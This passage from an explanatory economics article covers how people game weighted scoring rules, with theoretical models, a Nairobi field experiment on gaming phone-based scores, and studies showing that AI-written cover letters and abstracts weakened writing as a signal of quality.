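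An invented version shows how this can work. A company asks about one of ten topics. A qualified candidate can prepare a topic in one day and an unqualified candidate can memorize it in three, and the job is worth four days of work to either. The company can choose how much to reveal:

| What candidates know | Qualified candidates | Unqualified candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the topic | Do not prepare, and fail | Do not prepare, and fail |
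| It is one of two topics | Prepare both, and pass | Do not prepare, and fail |
| The exact topic | Prepare it, and pass | Memorize it, and pass |

With two possible topics, a candidate who prepares one has a 50% chance of getting the job, and that chance is worth two days of work. Qualified candidates, who need one day to prepare a topic, will therefore do so, while unqualified candidates, who need three, won't. The result depends on Spence's condition that qualified candidates can prepare with less effort. The company must also know what candidates already believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best amount to reveal can be computationally intractable.

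Secrecy may also be unfair, because different groups can learn different parts of a hidden rule. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022), people infer the rule from the results of friends and acquaintances. Even when the evaluator chooses the weights that most improve true quality overall, one group's true quality can fall because its members put their effort into the wrong things. This risk disappears under some conditions, such as when the groups face similar costs. Publishing the rule would give the groups the same information, but would not remove the differences in their costs.

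### Should the weights be random?

Randomness is easier to justify in yes-or-no decisions than in graded scores, because a fixed cutoff gives people just below it a strong reason to game it. The school could instead admit students by lottery, with a chance of admission that rises by half a percentage point per book, from zero at 100 books to 100% at 300. An extra book would then be worth $5 to a family and cost $10, so nobody would buy any. The drawback is that a child from a home with 150 books has a 25% chance of getting in, while one from a home with 250 has a 25% chance of being turned away.

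According to Podimata, Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg found that the most accurate rule may have to be random in some settings of this kind. They also found that noisier cues sometimes make decisions more accurate and fairer across groups. But random decisions can raise legal problems, and a rejected applicant may find it hard to accept that somebody with the same record got in.

For graded scores with linear weights, Ball shows that randomizing the weights cannot help the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in Frankel and Kartik's model, with m = 1, tosses a coin to choose a weight of 0.39 or 0.79 after producers have acted. Producers respond to the average, 0.59, so they game exactly as much as they would if the weight were always 0.59. The coin toss only adds error, which raises the evaluator's loss from 0.29 to 0.34.

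### When gaming becomes improvement

All of these models treat a higher cue as gaming. If producers raise the cue by improving their work, discouraging them may be a mistake.

A small extension of Frankel and Kartik's model shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction s of every increase in the cue is a real increase in quality, and the evaluator wants to predict quality after producers have responded. The loss becomes

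(1 − β)² + m²β²(β − s)².

With m = 3 and s = 0, the best weight is 0.33 and the loss is 0.56, as before. If half of each increase is real, the best weight rises to about 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.19. If all of it is real, the naive weight of 1 gives perfect predictions, and average quality rises too.

The evaluator therefore has to discover which cues cause quality, as Miller and colleagues proved. An evaluator who can change the weights and observe the results has an advantage over one who has only old data. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that regular refitting can identify these cues. In its example, a university finds that applicants' school grades and the make of their parents' car both predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones for the campus visit. Their children do no better as students, so the link between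 cars and success weakens, and cars get less weight in the next regression. Grades keep their weight because students respond to it by studying harder, which improves their later performance.

Refitting can therefore be harmful in one model and useful in another. In Frankel and Kartik's model, raising the cue never improves quality, so refitting only tracks the current amount of gaming. In the university's case, people's responses act as experiments that show which cues affect quality. Bechavod and colleagues also fit each regression to all the data so far, and prove that the weights approach the true causal ones once enough people have changed each cue.

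Their result requires real investment in the cues. If students bought forged transcripts, a higher grade would not mean more learning, and the university could wrongly conclude that grades don't matter. It is also hard to separate the effects of cues that always change together. The evaluator also has to observe true quality afterwards. A university can see how its students do, but a website ranking millions of answers usually cannot check them, and Dawes's graduate school would have to wait twenty years to see how its students turned out.

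Even an evaluator who knows which cues affect the outcome has to decide what the weights are meant to achieve. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) treats better outcomes for the people being scored as a separate goal from accurate prediction. An evaluator might give a large weight to a cue that people can easily improve because of the improvement this encourages, even if the cue predicts poorly.

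### Assumptions that reverse the advice

The advice to lower the weight on a gameable cue depends on how producers differ. If they all have the same gaming ability, the evaluator can subtract the effect of gaming and keep the naive weight. But if the cue has a maximum, such as full marks in a test, producers of different quality may all reach it. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that a lower weight helps again in this case.

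The best weight also depends on whether gaming ability is related to quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also sell worse products. A little gaming by the worst producers makes everyone's cues more alike, so the evaluator may need a weight slightly above 1 to restore the differences. The best weight is then still below the refitted one but no longer below the naive one.

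An evaluator may also value gaming ability itself, for example because students who are good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses that have tests too. If the evaluator wants to predict a weighted average of quality and gaming ability, and the two are independent as before, the best weight can be higher than the refitted one. This happens when gaming ability has more than about 38% of the weight in that average for m = 1, and more than about 57% for m = 3.

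The same can happen if the evaluator benefits directly from a higher cue, as an employer does when workers produce more to win a promotion. An evaluator who cares about the effort producers waste should instead cut the weight further.

The size of the right cut depends on m, and in this example it is safer to overestimate gaming than to underestimate it. An evaluator who believes m is 1 when it is really 3 will choose a weight of 0.59 and have a loss of 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the cue. One who believes m is 3 when it is really 1 will choose a weight of 0.33 and have a loss of 0.46, when 0.29 was possible.

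Podimata's review describes similar difficulties in yes-or-no decisions. Elan and Nir Rosenfeld found that a rule designed for one assumed cost of gaming may offer no useful guarantee if the assumption is even slightly wrong. They proposed designing for the worst case within a range of costs. Meena Jagadeesan and others showed that standard methods can also fail when people do not respond exactly as the model assumes. Podimata concludes that the field still needs a concrete application in which to test its methods against others. Any such test must begin by measuring what gaming costs real people, as an experiment in Kenya did.

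## Field tests of published weights and cheaper cues

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight describe an experiment in Nairobi with scoring rules designed to account for gaming. As far as they know, nobody had tried such rules before on people with a real reason to game them.

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders grant small loans by phone and judge applicants by their phone use. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Bloomberg reported a fraud in which someone spent several months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

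### Paying people to look like high earners

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave people money instead. Working with the Busara Center in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app called Smart Sensing. The app recorded data for more than 1,000 possible cues, including when people called and texted, which apps they used and how they charged their phones.

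Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and it paid participants their winnings a week later. In the last part of the study, one challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others rewarded people for looking intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The formula's estimate determined the payment, so people could earn more by changing any behavior that had a weight. Sending fewer texts for a week doesn't raise a person's underlying income, so any such change was gaming.

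The researchers randomly chose who would see the weights. Some participants learned only what the app was designed to guess. Others also saw how much each behavior would add or subtract, and could try different amounts on a calculator with sliders. Among those who knew only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the weights.

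### Measuring what each behavior costs

Before these challenges, the researchers spent 19 weeks recruiting participants and measuring how easily participants could change each behavior. Each week, a participant got either no incentive or a simple offer, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers picked the behavior and the amount at random, so differences between people with different offers came from the offers or from chance.

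They assumed, as Frankel and Kartik do, that the cost of gaming is quadratic. Moving a behavior by a units from its usual level costs a person ca²/2, where c measures how hard that behavior is to change. For someone who earns β cents per action, this gives

change in behavior = β / c.

A large response to a small payment therefore means a low c. By these estimates, paying one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead to only two more calls. Payments hardly changed average call length.

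People also differed in gaming ability. When the researchers included differences they could not explain, someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a behavior as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then used the costs much as Hennessy and Goodhart suggest, testing each candidate set of weights on data altered to include the gaming those weights would cause. They averaged the error over randomly drawn levels of gaming ability, since a lender would not know how good each applicant was at gaming. The adjusted rule used the weights that had the smallest average error after adding the usual lasso penalty on large weights. The standard rule came from an ordinary lasso regression on the original data. Each rule could use at most three behaviors, partly so that people could read it on a small screen.

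### One rule before and after adjustment

The table shows the two rules for guessing who was a high earner. Weights are in cents per call or text, and the last two columns are calculated from the cost formula for a typical person.

| Behavior during the week | Cost c | Standard weight | Adjusted weight | Expected change, standard | Expected change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
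| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Constant | – | 301.1 | 304.6 | – | – |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. Calls are fairly hard to change, so the adjustment reduced their weight by only 13%, compared with 73% for texts sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which people found somewhat harder to change.

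### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured each rule's error by the typical gap, in dollars, between what it paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics. Averaged over all the challenges, the errors were:

| Rule | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the adjusted rule's by 11%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a published adjusted one would raise the error by 9.3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (revised July 2023), reported smaller increases: 17% and 6% for the first two, and less than 8% for moving from secret to disclosed rules. The online appendix of August 2026 gives the same error values as the table, so the higher figures are current.

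When the weights were disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income rule alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), because the comparison had only 90 weekly results for one rule and 74 for the other.

A check in the appendix makes the loss of accuracy from disclosure less certain than the benefit of the adjustment. The check leaves out people whom the researchers had already paid to change one of the behaviors in the rule. Among the rest, the adjusted rule still had a smaller error than the standard rule when both were disclosed ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard rule's error was $5.12 when it was kept secret, so disclosure appeared to improve it. The $5.12 figure is imprecise (standard error $0.45), and disclosure probably did not help.

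The cost model also predicted far more gaming of the standard rules than took place, putting their average error after disclosure at $7.78. For the adjusted rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that an evaluator may not need to know costs exactly, as long as the estimates can rule out weights that would invite heavy gaming.

### Small stakes and short challenges

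The rewards for gaming the rules were small. Someone who made ten more calls and sent 50 fewer daytime texts in a week would have earned 26 cents more under the standard income rule and 11 cents more under the adjusted one. Total payments averaged between $3 and $4, not far from a typical digital loan of $4.80. But if a large loan or a job depended on the score, people might buy a second phone or write software to place calls, and the costs measured in Nairobi would no longer apply. Each challenge lasted only a week, so people had little time to find tricks and pass them on.

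The adjustment may help less elsewhere. The researchers preferred to reward characteristics for which the standard and adjusted rules differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules especially sensitive to gaming.

Phone use was also a weak cue to begin with. It explained about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so using it reduces the error by only about 1.5% compared with paying everyone the same amount. Even slight gaming can cancel a gain that small.

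All the rules were short weighted sums. The researchers treated each behavior's cost as separate because they could not measure precisely how paying for one behavior affected others. A lender's formula may have hundreds of interacting cues, and borrowers may be unable to understand it even if the lender publishes it.

### Cheaper ways to adjust a rule

Few evaluators can spend months paying people to change their behavior. The researchers therefore used their model of how hard each behavior is to change to compare simpler methods. One method dropped the half of the behaviors that were easiest to change, then fitted a standard rule to the rest. Another replaced the measured difficulty of changing each behavior with guesses from a survey of 171 people, including 13 experts. The table gives the predicted errors after disclosure.

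| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Standard, without the easier half of behaviors | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Adjusted, with guessed costs | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Adjusted, with measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, using guessed costs gave about 80% of the full adjustment's improvement, and dropping the easily changed behaviors gave 96%. For intelligence, neither shortcut helped, though even the full adjustment was worth only about a cent. An evaluator would need to know which behaviors are easy to change before dropping them. The real gains may also be smaller than these figures, since standard rules did better than the model predicted.

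The researchers also simulated regular refitting. The refitted rules came close to the adjusted ones after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, they eventually did worse than the original rule.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Disclosure in Nairobi changed what people knew about the weights but did not make text messages easier to send. Job applicants already knew that employers like a letter written for the job, and language models let them produce one in seconds.

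In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a brief cover letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared letters from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with letters from late March 2024 onward.

A language model graded each letter on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post and understood the task. If a letter was almost identical to another by the same worker, Galdin and Silbert set its tailoring scores to zero. In a small sample they checked by hand, the model's grades differed from a person's no more than two people's grades differed from each other. They measured effort by the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

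In the earlier period, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Higher-scoring letters usually took more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. We would expect this under Spence's condition if better workers find good letters easier to write.

In the later period, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored letter, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time.

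Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information about ability. The ablest fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed such shifts in actual hiring. In the simulation, employers could compare only prices and track records, and abler workers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset employers' losses from hiring weaker workers.

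### Did the letters change, or the applicants?

The mix of applicants also changed during the same period. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and the share from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 12.5% to 20.7%. If many of these newcomers were weak workers with polished letters, tailoring would predict success less well even if established workers' letters were as informative as before.

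*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides a better test with data from the same site. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes cover letters, available only to members paying at least $8.95 a month. Using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023, Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed among members with and without access. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, so their results do not depend on a language model's judgment.

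Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most, so letters from different workers became more alike.

Once the tool was available, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) fell by 51.8%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. The change appeared within a month, which is fast for a gradual shift in who uses the site. It was larger among experienced employers.

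Letters written without the tool also lost value, as one would expect if employers could not tell them from letters written with it. This is evidence that the fall did not come only from weak workers adopting the tool. Suppose 80 of 100 able workers and 20 of 100 less able ones write tailored letters by hand. A tailored letter then has an 80% chance of coming from an able worker. If a tool lets everyone else send one too, that chance drops to 50% for every tailored letter, including the 80 that able workers still write themselves.

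This test is not decisive. Some of the other letters probably came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the site released its tool. The comparison between members measures the tool's effect on letters, but the fall in the letters' value was measured by a before-and-after comparison of the whole market. A change in who applied may therefore have contributed to the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

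Employers turned to workers' records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarizes past work, rose by 22%. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but new workers have none. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages during these months, so the losses that Galdin and Silbert simulated had not appeared. Galdin and Silbert assumed that letters had become useless, but the site's tool wrote only 16.8% of letters after its launch.

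Editing the AI-written letters may still have helped, though most workers did little or none. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer on a draft than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average chance for such applications. But workers may have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited them, in which case the editing itself may not have helped.

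### Complex writing in research papers

Reviewers sometimes treat good writing as a sign of good work, since scientists who write well may also be more careful in their research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether good writing is still a sign of good work. They used more than 260,000 papers posted since 2023 on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network.

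To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same patterns in newer abstracts. They measured complexity by word and sentence length, and counted a paper as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held on all three servers and after allowing for field and month. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, including rejected ones. The article's text gives the direction of these relationships but not their size.

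If AI lets any author write complex prose with little effort, reviewers should learn nothing about a paper's quality from how complex its prose is. That can explain why complexity stopped being a good sign, but not so easily why it became a bad one. The reversal could be due to differences in who used the tools and how. Authors with weaker papers may have let a model write more of the text. More complex writing would then go with weaker research even if AI had not changed the quality of anyone's work.

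The detection method could produce the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues say it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. Those authors' papers are then counted as written without AI, which leaves the "AI-assisted" group with a larger share of authors who barely edited.

Kusumegi and colleagues state that they have not established cause and effect and that researchers who adopt language models may differ from those who do not. They followed the same researchers over time to study productivity, and found that adopters posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar non-adopters, depending on the server. But to study writing, they compared different papers and did not follow each author before and after adoption. The writing analysis is good evidence that complex writing is now a misleading cue for detectably AI-assisted papers, but much weaker evidence about why it is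 misleading.

Productivity rose most, by up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them probably write in English as a second language, so the old link between polished English and publication may have partly reflected fluency rather than the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on writing may pay more attention to authors' reputations and institutions. Some editors might turn to citation counts, which researchers can also game. Either change could undo some of the gains for researchers at Asian institutions.

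### Known weights and cheap writing

In Frankel and Kartik's terms, people in Nairobi learned the weights through disclosure. Language models made written cues easier for everyone to manipulate. They probably also changed who was best at gaming those cues, because they helped weak writers most.

Keeping the weights secret helps only when producers do not already know what to do. Participants in Nairobi who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners mostly changed their behavior in the wrong direction. Freelancers could see without being told that a tailored letter would help, so secrecy would not have helped employers.

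Björkegren and colleagues could also measure costs in advance and set their weights accordingly, because the cost of sending a text changed little during the study. An employer who measured in mid-2022 how much effort a good cover letter took would have had an outdated estimate within a year. Measuring again might restore a sensible weight, but only until the next tool made good letters even easier to write.
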